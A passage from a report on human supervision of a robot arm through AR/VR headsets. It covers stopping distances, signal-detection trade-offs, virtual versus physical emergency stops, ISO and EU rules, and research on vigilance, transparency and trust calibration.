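| The supervisor presses the button | 0.2 s | 10 cm |
| The arm brakes | 0.3 s | 15 cm |
| Total | 1.7 s | 85 cm |

The total equals the full reach of the bench arm. It is slightly too high, because the arm slows down as it brakes. If it slows at a steady rate, it covers half the distance in the last stage:

distance = speed × (display + notice + decide + press + brake / 2)

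This gives about 78 cm, which is still most of the arm's reach. If the danger first appears when the arm is 50 cm from the box, the arm will hit it even if the supervisor reacts without hesitating.

A display can shorten the first three stages but not the last two. It can also lengthen the first. If the headset relies on a planner that rechecks the path every 1.33 seconds, the display delay could grow from 0.1 to 1.33 seconds. The total would then be 2.93 seconds, during which the arm would travel nearly 1.5 m.

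The greatest benefit of a preview is that the supervisor can begin to stop the robot earlier. If stopping the arm takes 1.7 seconds and the headset shows a path that ends in a box three seconds ahead, the supervisor has 1.3 seconds to spare. A display of a learned policy's next actions may not provide enough warning. At 20 actions a second, a ten-action chunk covers only half a second, while stopping takes 34 actions. Even an alert supervisor who saw a collision appear at the end of that chunk could not stop the arm in time. Halving the arm's speed to a quarter of a metre per second reduces the distance it travels in 1.7 seconds to about 43 cm and doubles the time before any given collision.

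People in the collision-judging experiment took an average of 12 seconds to judge a plan in the headset. That is fast enough for approving a plan beforehand but too slow for stopping the robot during motion, since the bench arm could travel 6 m in that time. The standard deviation was 8.4 seconds, so a participant one standard deviation slower than average took about 20 seconds. Participants achieved a sensitivity of 1.79 while taking 12 seconds on average, and a supervisor with only half a second to decide would probably be less accurate.

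Requiring approval before each motion leaves the arm idle while the supervisor decides. If each trip to the tray takes six seconds and each approval takes 12, the arm moves only a third of the time. The supervisor could instead judge the next trip while the arm makes the current one. That keeps the arm busier, but nobody is watching the current motion, and the worker has more time to move something between the next plan's approval and its start.

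### When most stops are needless

Even a supervisor with good judgement will mostly stop safe plans if dangerous ones are rare. Suppose that one plan in a hundred is bad and that the supervisor uses a neutral criterion, which means being as likely to stop a good plan as to miss a bad one. With Φ as the reverse of the function *z*, converting a point on the normal curve back into a proportion, the two rates are

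hit rate *H* = Φ(*d'* / 2)

false alarm rate *F* = 1 − Φ(*d'* / 2)

If *p* is the share of plans that are bad, the share of stops that are justified is

*p* · *H* / (*p* · *H* + (1 − *p*) · *F*)

A *d'* of 1.79, the average with the headset, gives a hit rate of about 0.81 and a false alarm rate of about 0.19. A *d'* of 0.94, the average with the monitor, gives 0.68 and 0.32. In 1,000 plans, 10 of them bad, the results would be:

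| | Headset (*d'* = 1.79) | Monitor (*d'* = 0.94) |
|---|---|---|
| Bad plans stopped | 8 | 7 |
| Bad plans missed | 2 | 3 |
| Good plans stopped | 184 | 316 |
| Share of stops that are justified | 4% | 2% |

The headset's main advantage here is avoiding 132 needless stops, as it catches only one more bad plan. The calculation also slightly overstates the headset's performance, because the formula implies that participants judged 81 per cent of motions correctly with it, when they actually judged 76 per cent correctly. At 76 per cent, about 3 per cent of stops would be justified.

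A supervisor does not have to use a neutral criterion. The best criterion depends on what each kind of mistake costs. The supervisor should stop a plan when the evidence is at least *β* times as likely to come from a bad plan as from a good one, where

*β* = ((1 − *p*) / *p*) × (cost of a needless stop / cost of a missed fault)

A neutral criterion corresponds to *β* = 1. With one bad plan in a hundred, it is the best choice only if a missed fault costs 99 times as much as a needless stop. If a needless stop wastes 30 seconds, that would be a fault that costs about 50 minutes, such as a broken gripper. For the headset's *d'* of 1.79, the best criterion at three different costs gives these results:

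| Cost of a missed fault, in needless stops | Bad plans stopped, of 10 | Good plans stopped, of 990 | Share of stops that are justified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5 | 36 | 12% |
| 99 | 8 | 184 | 4% |
| 1,000 | 9.9 | 648 | 1.5% |

If a fault would only crush a cheap box, the supervisor does best to stop the arm rarely and let half of the bad plans through. If a fault could injure the worker, the supervisor should stop about two-thirds of the good plans, and the arm would get little done. Changing the criterion can't remove this trade-off, because it comes from the supervisor's limited sensitivity and the rarity of bad plans.

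One practical response is to shorten needless stops. Rosen and colleagues considered false alarms a problem because they would slow the work considerably. If the arm can resume after a pause with a single command, a needless stop might take 5 seconds instead of 30. The 184 needless stops would then take about 15 minutes instead of 92, so the supervisor could be more cautious.

Software can also select the plans that need a person's attention. Suppose it flags 100 of the 1,000 plans, including all 10 bad ones. With a neutral criterion, the supervisor would still stop 8 bad plans but only about 17 good ones, so about a third of the stops would be justified. Like renewed approval, this fails when the camera misses a box, because the software would not flag a route through it.

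In all of these cases, some bad plans reach the arm. Where these could hurt people, the robot needs a protective system that does not depend on the supervisor, such as a scanner that halts the arm when someone comes too close.

### Why a virtual button is not an emergency stop

An emergency stop is usually a red button on a yellow background, wired into a part of the robot's control system dedicated to safety. A headset can display a picture of the button or treat a raised hand as a stop command, but neither has the properties that make the real button dependable.

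For a gesture to stop the arm, the headset's cameras must capture the hand and its software must recognise the gesture. The application must then send a message over the wireless network, another computer must pass it on, and the robot's controller must act on it. If each step worked 99.9 per cent of the time and failures were independent, about one stop command in 200 would fail. Gestures are probably less reliable than that. Gadre and colleagues note that imperfect hand tracking makes gestures less dependable than mouse clicks, especially for people new to the HoloLens.

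The two kinds of stop also respond differently to a fault. A wired emergency stop breaks a circuit, so a cut cable stops the robot too, whereas a virtual button sends a message that never arrives if the connection fails, and the arm keeps moving. Engineers can make a lost connection stop the arm by letting it move only while it keeps receiving a signal from the headset, although a frozen application might go on sending that signal. In Chan and colleagues' system, the virtual arm copied the real arm's movements, which showed participants that the link was working. A supervisor could use the same cue, but would have to notice that the virtual arm had frozen.

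An emergency stop has to be available to everyone near the robot. The worker at the bench has no headset and needs a button within reach. The supervisor needs a physical button too, because they may have taken the headset off or its battery may have run out. Someone wearing a closed VR headset cannot see the button, so they need to hold it or have it fixed where they can find it by touch.

After an emergency stop, the robot must stay still until someone deliberately resets the button, and the reset alone must not restart it. An ordinary software stop may not last, because software such as MoveIt can replan and start the robot moving again.

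A virtual stop button can still be useful in addition to the physical one. It suits a supervisor who doubts a plan and wants a closer look, because a pause is easy to undo. The headset should label the virtual button "pause" so that nobody confuses it with the physical button, which is for danger.

### What current rules ask for

ISO 10218:2025 is the main international safety standard for industrial robots. Part 1 covers the robot, and Part 2 covers the complete installation, including guards and sensors. The standard distinguishes an emergency stop, which a person triggers by hand, from a protective stop, which a safeguard such as a scanner triggers. It also sets reliability levels for the parts of the control system that carry out safety functions. One common level, performance level d in ISO 13849-1, allows an average of less than one dangerous failure per million hours. Consumer headsets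 and wireless networks do not come with evidence that they meet this level.

The standard also affects how a supervisor can take over. Someone who guides an industrial arm from inside its guarded area normally has to hold an enabling switch, which stops the arm if they let go or clench their hand. The usual speed limit in this mode is a quarter of a metre per second. A headset that let its wearer drag the arm would have to work alongside that switch.

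ISO standards are voluntary unless a law or contract refers to them. In the European Union, the Machinery Directive contains the binding rules for robots until 20 January 2027, when the Machinery Regulation replaces it, according to a Northern Ireland Assembly document. Both require most machines to have emergency stop devices that people can see and reach quickly, as a backup to other safeguards. The Regulation adds rules for machines whose behaviour changes through learning, including that it must be possible to correct them at all times to keep them safe. For autonomous mobile machines, it requires a function that lets a supervisor receive information and stop the machine remotely. This requirement would not apply to the bench arm, which is not mobile.

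Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that the people overseeing a high-risk AI system be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and bring it to a safe halt with a stop button or a similar procedure. The article also mentions the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. It sets no minimum rate for detecting faults and no time limit for a stop, so a robot could have the required button and still travel 85 cm before a supervisor managed to stop it.

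Article 14 will no longer apply directly to most robots. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the AI Act in July 2026 and moved machinery out of its full high-risk regime (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*). The European Commission must add requirements to the Machinery Regulation that reflect those in the AI Act, including human oversight, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. The rules for high-risk systems that remain under the AI Act apply from 2 December 2027 for listed uses and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026).

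The new machinery requirements will cover only AI that counts as high-risk, for example because it is a safety component. Under the amending regulation, this depends on the purpose the provider gives the system. AI meant to prevent injury performs a safety function, while AI meant solely for user assistance, automation or convenience does not. A headset feature that uses AI to highlight doubtful stretches of a robot's path could count as performing a safety function or not, depending on whether its maker sells it as protection or as assistance.

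Until the new requirements exist, manufacturers can use standards written for the AI Act to show that their machines comply. As of October 2026, European Parliament Research lists only one such standard for high-risk systems as published. It covers quality management, so there is not yet one for human oversight. Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, object that standards cannot create protections that the law does not guarantee. They describe a forklift whose AI braking system fails to recognise a person, with no warning to the driver and no record that could explain the failure. The French occupational-safety body EUROGIP notes that the legislator's stated aim is to reorganise the obligations, not remove them, but that their effect will depend on what the Commission writes.

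## Attention, trust and workload in supervisory control

A stop button is useful only if the supervisor is watching when something goes wrong, and most headset experiments make sure that people are watching. In the collision-judging experiment by Rosen and colleagues, people using the headset took less than three minutes on average to judge all 14 motions, half of which ended in a collision. By contrast, if the bench arm makes a trip every 30 seconds and one plan in a hundred is bad, an eight-hour working shift contains 960 trips and about ten bad plans, or one every 50 minutes.

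No published experiment appears to have tested whether a headset still helps after hours of watching for faults this rare. Research on attention gives several reasons to expect the benefit to shrink.

### How attention fails

Vigilance, the ability to keep watching for something that seldom happens, declines quickly. In the 1940s, the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a moving pointer for two hours and report its occasional double-length jumps. They missed more jumps after the first half hour. Nearly all of the ten bad plans at the bench would come after that point.

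Complacency means checking an automated system less than its reliability warrants. In a 2010 review, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey linked complacency to competition for attention. It appears when people have other work alongside the automated task. It affects experts as well as novices, and practice alone does not remove it. A complacent supervisor may miss a fault because no alarm sounded, or approve a plan despite visible signs that it is wrong.

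Skipping a check can even look sensible. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024) describes theories in which people direct their attention to whatever information they expect to be most valuable. Suppose that one plan in a hundred is bad, that a check catches 81 per cent of bad plans, and that a missed fault wastes ten minutes. The average time saved by a check is

0.01 × 0.81 × 600 seconds ≈ 4.9 seconds

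but the check itself takes about 12 seconds. On time alone, the supervisor does better to approve everything. The answer changes if a fault could injure the worker, but hundreds of harmless trips give the supervisor little reminder of that.

A supervisor who has not been following the arm is out of the loop and has to work out what is happening before acting. After an alarm, they have to find the box the arm is heading for and decide whether the arm will go round it. If this takes five seconds, the arm will probably have reached the box. A preview should shorten this step because it shows the whole route at once. It helps less with vigilance because the supervisor still has to look at it.

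### Graphics in the line of sight

A headset should save attention by putting information where the supervisor is already looking. Tanke tested this in *Improving Situational Awareness during Human-Robot Interaction using a Head-Mounted Display* (2013), using a mock orange-packing station where people worked beside a robot arm. They reacted to changes in the arm's internal state in one experiment and to its intended goal in another. They reacted faster when the headset showed this information on a virtual arm than when it showed nothing.

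Faster reactions would shorten the "notice" stage of stopping an arm. But participants were reacting to the same information that the graphics showed, so the experiment could not measure what else they missed. They also wore the headset in both conditions, so the comparison leaves out any drawbacks of wearing it.

People may look straight at something and not notice it because they are attending to graphics in the same place. Aviation researchers found this problem with head-up displays, which draw flight data on a transparent screen in front of the pilot. In NASA simulator research around 1980, some pilots landing with such a display failed to notice another aircraft on the runway. In the search-and-rescue experiment by Qu and colleagues, the headset freed people from looking at a map but did not make them significantly more aware of their surroundings, which hints at a similar problem.

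To measure what people miss in this way, an experiment would need events that the graphics don't mark and a group without headsets.

### Three levels of transparency

In this field, transparency is how well a display lets people understand what an automated system intends to do, why, and what outcome it predicts. *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014) proposed a model for the US Army that divides this information into three levels.

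| Level | What the display provides | Example on the bench |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The system's state, goal and proposed action | A ring round the tray and a line along the route |
| 2 | Its reasons, and the constraints it took into account | A highlight on the box that forced a detour |
| 3 | The outcome it predicts, with the likelihood of success and any uncertainty | "Part in tray in 6 seconds, grip uncertain" |

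The levels are adapted from Endsley's three levels of situation awareness, but they describe what a display provides rather than what a person knows. Endsley's levels also build on one another, whereas Chen and colleagues suggest that a person in a hurry may need only the proposed action and its projected outcome, without the reasons. Bhaskara (2017) reports in *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* that nobody had tested this suggestion.

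Most headset previews supply level 1 and part of level 3 but leave out the robot's reasons, which can matter. If the arm takes a long detour, the preview alone doesn't show whether it is avoiding a real box or one that the worker has removed but the robot still registers. Highlighting the supposed obstacle would show which, because if the box were gone, the supervisor would see the highlight around empty space.

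More information also takes more effort to read. Chen and colleagues expected workload to rise with transparency unless designers combined the information into simple graphics or had the software do some of the calculation.

### Accepting good advice and rejecting bad

In *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management*, Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016) tested how transparency affects people directing a mixed team of unmanned vehicles. For each mission, software recommended one plan and offered an alternative. Participants completed eight missions at each of three levels of transparency. In three of the eight missions at each level, the recommended plan was wrong because of outside information, such as intelligence reports or what the commander wanted.

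The simplest display gave only the plan. The next added reasons, such as the vehicles' speed and coverage, and the fullest also marked what was uncertain, for example how fog would affect speed. Bhaskara reports the rates from which these figures come:

| Display | Correct advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected | Sensitivity (*d'*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan only | 76% | 55% | 0.8 |
| Plan and reasons | 87% | 67% | 1.6 |
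| Plan, reasons and uncertainty | 89% | 81% | 2.1 |

The sensitivity values are approximate because they come from average rates rather than each person's results. A hit means accepting correct advice, and a false alarm means accepting wrong advice. Response time and workload did not increase, despite the concern about extra reading.

For a supervisor, the important result is how often people rejected wrong advice, which rose substantially, from 55 to 81 per cent. But the advice was wrong more than a third of the time, which gave people good reason to stay alert. Bhaskara also notes that the supporting information was always accurate, even when the recommendation was not. By contrast, a robot that has failed to detect a box will also leave it out of its reasons.

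*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* reports an experiment in which the supporting information could be wrong. Each of 131 students completed 200 missions, with up to 25 seconds in each to choose between two unmanned vehicles. The software's advice was right 75 per cent of the time. The fuller display showed how the software had scored each vehicle and which conditions, such as rain, it had taken into account. If the software had left out the rain, the rain symbol appeared on the map but not on its chart, so a careful person could catch the error. The researchers also put harmless errors into some missions where the advice was right, so that people could not just reject any advice that came with a mistake.

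With the fuller display, people accepted correct advice more often, had higher sensitivity, made correct decisions faster and reported less workload. However, they did not reject wrong advice more often, and they were also more inclined to agree with the software.

This pattern would help productivity at the bench more than safety. Suppose a fuller display raises the share of good plans that the supervisor approves from 75 to 85 per cent, while the share of bad plans they reject stays at 70 per cent. Their sensitivity, or ability to tell good plans from bad, has increased. In 1,000 plans, 10 of them bad, needless stops fall from about 248 to 149, but the supervisor still catches seven bad plans and misses three.

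Other results are also mixed. Bhaskara describes an experiment by Wright and colleagues in which people guided a convoy using software that suggested routes. They accepted wrong advice less often when the software gave a reason, such as dense fog in the area, but the improvement disappeared when it also gave the time of the fog report. Response times did not differ between displays. Bhaskara infers from this that too much information can bring complacency back, although the extra detail may also have made the advice harder to judge. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* reports that greater transparency lowered both sensitivity and the rejection of wrong advice in a 2021 experiment led by Bhaskara.

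Reviews reach different conclusions about whether transparency improves performance. *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, a dissertation on automated collision avoidance, includes a review of 17 controlled experiments. The review found a general trend towards better awareness and performance without added workload, both when people responded to proposals and when they supervised. Rajabiyazdi, in *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency*, combined ten studies statistically and could not conclude that transparency improves task performance on average. These findings can both be right, since a trend across studies may be too small or inconsistent to produce a clear average. Even a clear average improvement would not establish that people catch more faults, because performance usually includes accepting good advice.

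### Watching several robots

One reason to automate is to let one person oversee several machines. If a robot can run for a time *R* between requests, and each request takes the supervisor a time *A*, the largest number of robots that one person can serve is about

1 + *R* / *A*

If each arm works for 60 seconds between approvals and each approval takes 12 seconds, one supervisor could handle six arms, but with no rest and only if the arms took turns perfectly. Approvals can wait in a queue, but the supervisor has to respond immediately when a collision is two seconds away. A supervisor who divides their attention equally among six arms has about a one-in-six chance of watching the faulty arm when the fault begins.

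An experiment in Madrid compared a screen with a VR headset for monitoring drones. The 24 participants, nearly all of them students, watched replays of missions in which two drones looked for fires and intruders. The screen showed a map and a data panel, while the headset put people inside a full-scale model of the area that they could move around. Each person watched one mission on the screen and another in VR. The experimenters stopped each mission twice and asked ten questions each time, including where the drones were, what they were doing and where they would go next.

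VR gave significantly better situation awareness and significantly lower workload than the screen. Immersion may not fully explain this, because VR also showed each drone's battery level and current task on a floating label, while people using the basic screen had to click on a drone to see them. Labels that are always visible might improve a screen as well.

Half of the interfaces also had software that predicted which drone mattered most and which was at risk. In VR, a spotlight followed the important drone and smoke surrounded one in danger. Such cues are meant to direct a supervisor's attention to the right robot, but the predictions had no significant effect on awareness or workload. The groups were too small to rule out an effect.

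The experiment measured how well people could follow the drones for a few minutes, but not whether they would intervene, because they had no way to command or stop a drone. The experimenters also gave ten seconds' warning before each pause for questions, which was enough time to look around and prepare, whereas a real fault comes without such warning.

More robots also mean more graphics, so a supervisor of six arms could face six overlapping paths, even if each is clear when shown alone. In *Toward Intuitive Interaction*, Yu, Jiamsanguanwong and Soh examined two HoloLens 2 interfaces for directing robots in an emergency, one with a grid of menus and the other with pop-ups attached to places in the scene. By tracing each step of the user's thinking, they found slow visual searches and graphics that hid other things. They note that task times, error rates and workload scores often miss such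 problems.

### Less mental effort, but no clear drop in collisions

Tornberg and colleagues compared AR, VR, augmented virtuality (a mostly virtual scene) and a free choice among the three, measuring workload and collisions.

| Average per person | AR | Augmented virtuality | VR | Free choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand (lower is better) | 7.7 | 14.1 | 14.8 | 6.9 |
| Collisions | 0.7 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 0.5 |

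The gap in mental demand between AR and VR was significant, but the differences in collisions were not (*p* = 0.274). The ten participants had only 7 collisions in AR and 11 in VR in total, so the study could easily have missed a real difference. It is equally possible that AR made the work more comfortable without making it safer.

In the free-choice condition, participants spent an average of 498 of the 600 seconds in the plain AR view, which left out information they could already see directly. They used a fuller AR view with the robot's map and sensor data for about 52 seconds, mostly while driving the robot to a new place. One participant said that seeing the mapped area helped in giving more precise directions. This suggests that a supervisor at the bench could limit clutter by calling up the full display only for a doubtful plan.

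All five collisions in this condition happened in the plain AR view, but people spent 83 per cent of their time there, so we would expect about four even if the view had no effect.

The participants were operators more than supervisors. The robot lacked safety features while using its arm, so they had to watch it constantly for collisions, which Tornberg and colleagues think added to their mental burden. Low mental demand is good for such an operator because it leaves attention to spare, but it is less clearly good for a supervisor, who may have so little to do that their attention drifts.

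### Trust that follows reliability

In many experiments with robot displays, researchers ask people how much they trust the robot and treat a higher score as a success. A better aim is calibrated trust, which means relying on the robot more when it is reliable and less when it is not. Chen and colleagues say they do not expect transparency to raise trust in general. If a display reveals that a system is unreliable, trust should fall.

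Suppose the bench arm's plans are good 98 per cent of the time when the boxes stand apart, and 70 per cent of the time when they touch, because the camera merges them. One supervisor approves plans at those same rates, while another approves 84 per cent in both cases. If the two cases are equally common, both supervisors approve 84 per cent overall and might give the same answer on a trust questionnaire, but only the first relies on the robot more when it is more reliable.

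Trust scores can therefore change independently of reliance. The graphics in Newbury and colleagues' handover experiment raised trust without making the robot more reliable. In the study that Yanco summarises, confidence feedback improved how people shared control but did not change their trust.

A supervisor whose reliance on advice is well calibrated may still approve the wrong plans. In the experiment with 131 students, about half also saw whether the software was "highly" or "somewhat" confident, and had learned that these labels meant 90 and 60 per cent. They appropriately relied on the advice less when confidence was lower. But they then rejected more correct advice as well as more wrong advice, and were no better at telling the two apart. Overall, they were no more accurate than people without the labels.

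Such labels may be more useful to a busy supervisor. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* cites earlier experiments in which graded alarms did improve performance. People in those experiments had a second task, and they may have depended more on the alarms because they had less time to check for themselves.

A preview lets the supervisor compare the drawn path with what the arm then does. After enough trips, they may learn that the arm's plans are dependable on the clear side of the bench but not near touching boxes. *Human-Autonomy Teaming And Agent Transparency* (2016) gives some support for this kind of learning. In user tests of two military interfaces, one for a ground robot and one for a team of robotic vehicles, people calibrated their trust more appropriately as transparency increased. Mercado and colleagues similarly found that people got better at both accepting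 good plans and rejecting bad ones. Neither study tested a preview in a headset.

### Approval without checking

A clear preview may also lead people to think checking is unnecessary. In *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes* (2023), greater transparency led people to verify automated advice less often but did not make their decisions more accurate. When the stakes were high, people normally checked more, took longer and rejected more of the wrong advice, but greater transparency removed the extra time. The researchers count less checking and faster decisions as benefits, which is reasonable if the advice is good, but supervisors are there to catch bad advice.

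Recommendations may be part of the problem. *Deciphering Automation Transparency* (2025) separated the effects of recommendations from those of extra information, which transparent systems often combine. With a recommendation, people chose vehicles faster and more accurately, but they were worse at judging whether the system's information was right. They seem to have examined the information more closely when they had to decide for themselves.

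A headset that draws only the robot's planned path leaves the supervisor to judge whether it is safe, whereas one that draws the path in green with the word "safe" makes that judgement for them. Leaving out the verdict also has a drawback, because the extra information in that experiment improved the choice of vehicle only when a recommendation came with it. A reasonable compromise might be for the software to mark a path as blocked when it finds a collision, but never to certify one as safe.

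None of these experiments varied how polished the graphics were, so the concern about polish is based on how previews work. The software draws a smooth, solid-looking arm from its model of the bench, and the arm looks just as convincing when the model is missing a box that is on the real bench.

Reminding people to be careful may not help. In *Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* (2025), participants whose trust did not match the system's performance received a message to take their time and check the display carefully. These messages did not make their use of the advice more accurate.

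Another remedy for rare faults comes from airport security, where X-ray software adds images of weapons to some scans of real luggage so that screeners see threats more often and their supervisors can measure how many they catch. A headset could insert bad previews in the same way while the arm stays still. One test in every 20 trips would add 48 bad plans to the roughly ten in a normal shift, so the supervisor would see one about every eight minutes. However, the preview would no longer always match what the robot is about to do. The software would have to reveal each test immediately and then show the real plan, and a supervisor who had seen many tests might mistake a real fault for a test.
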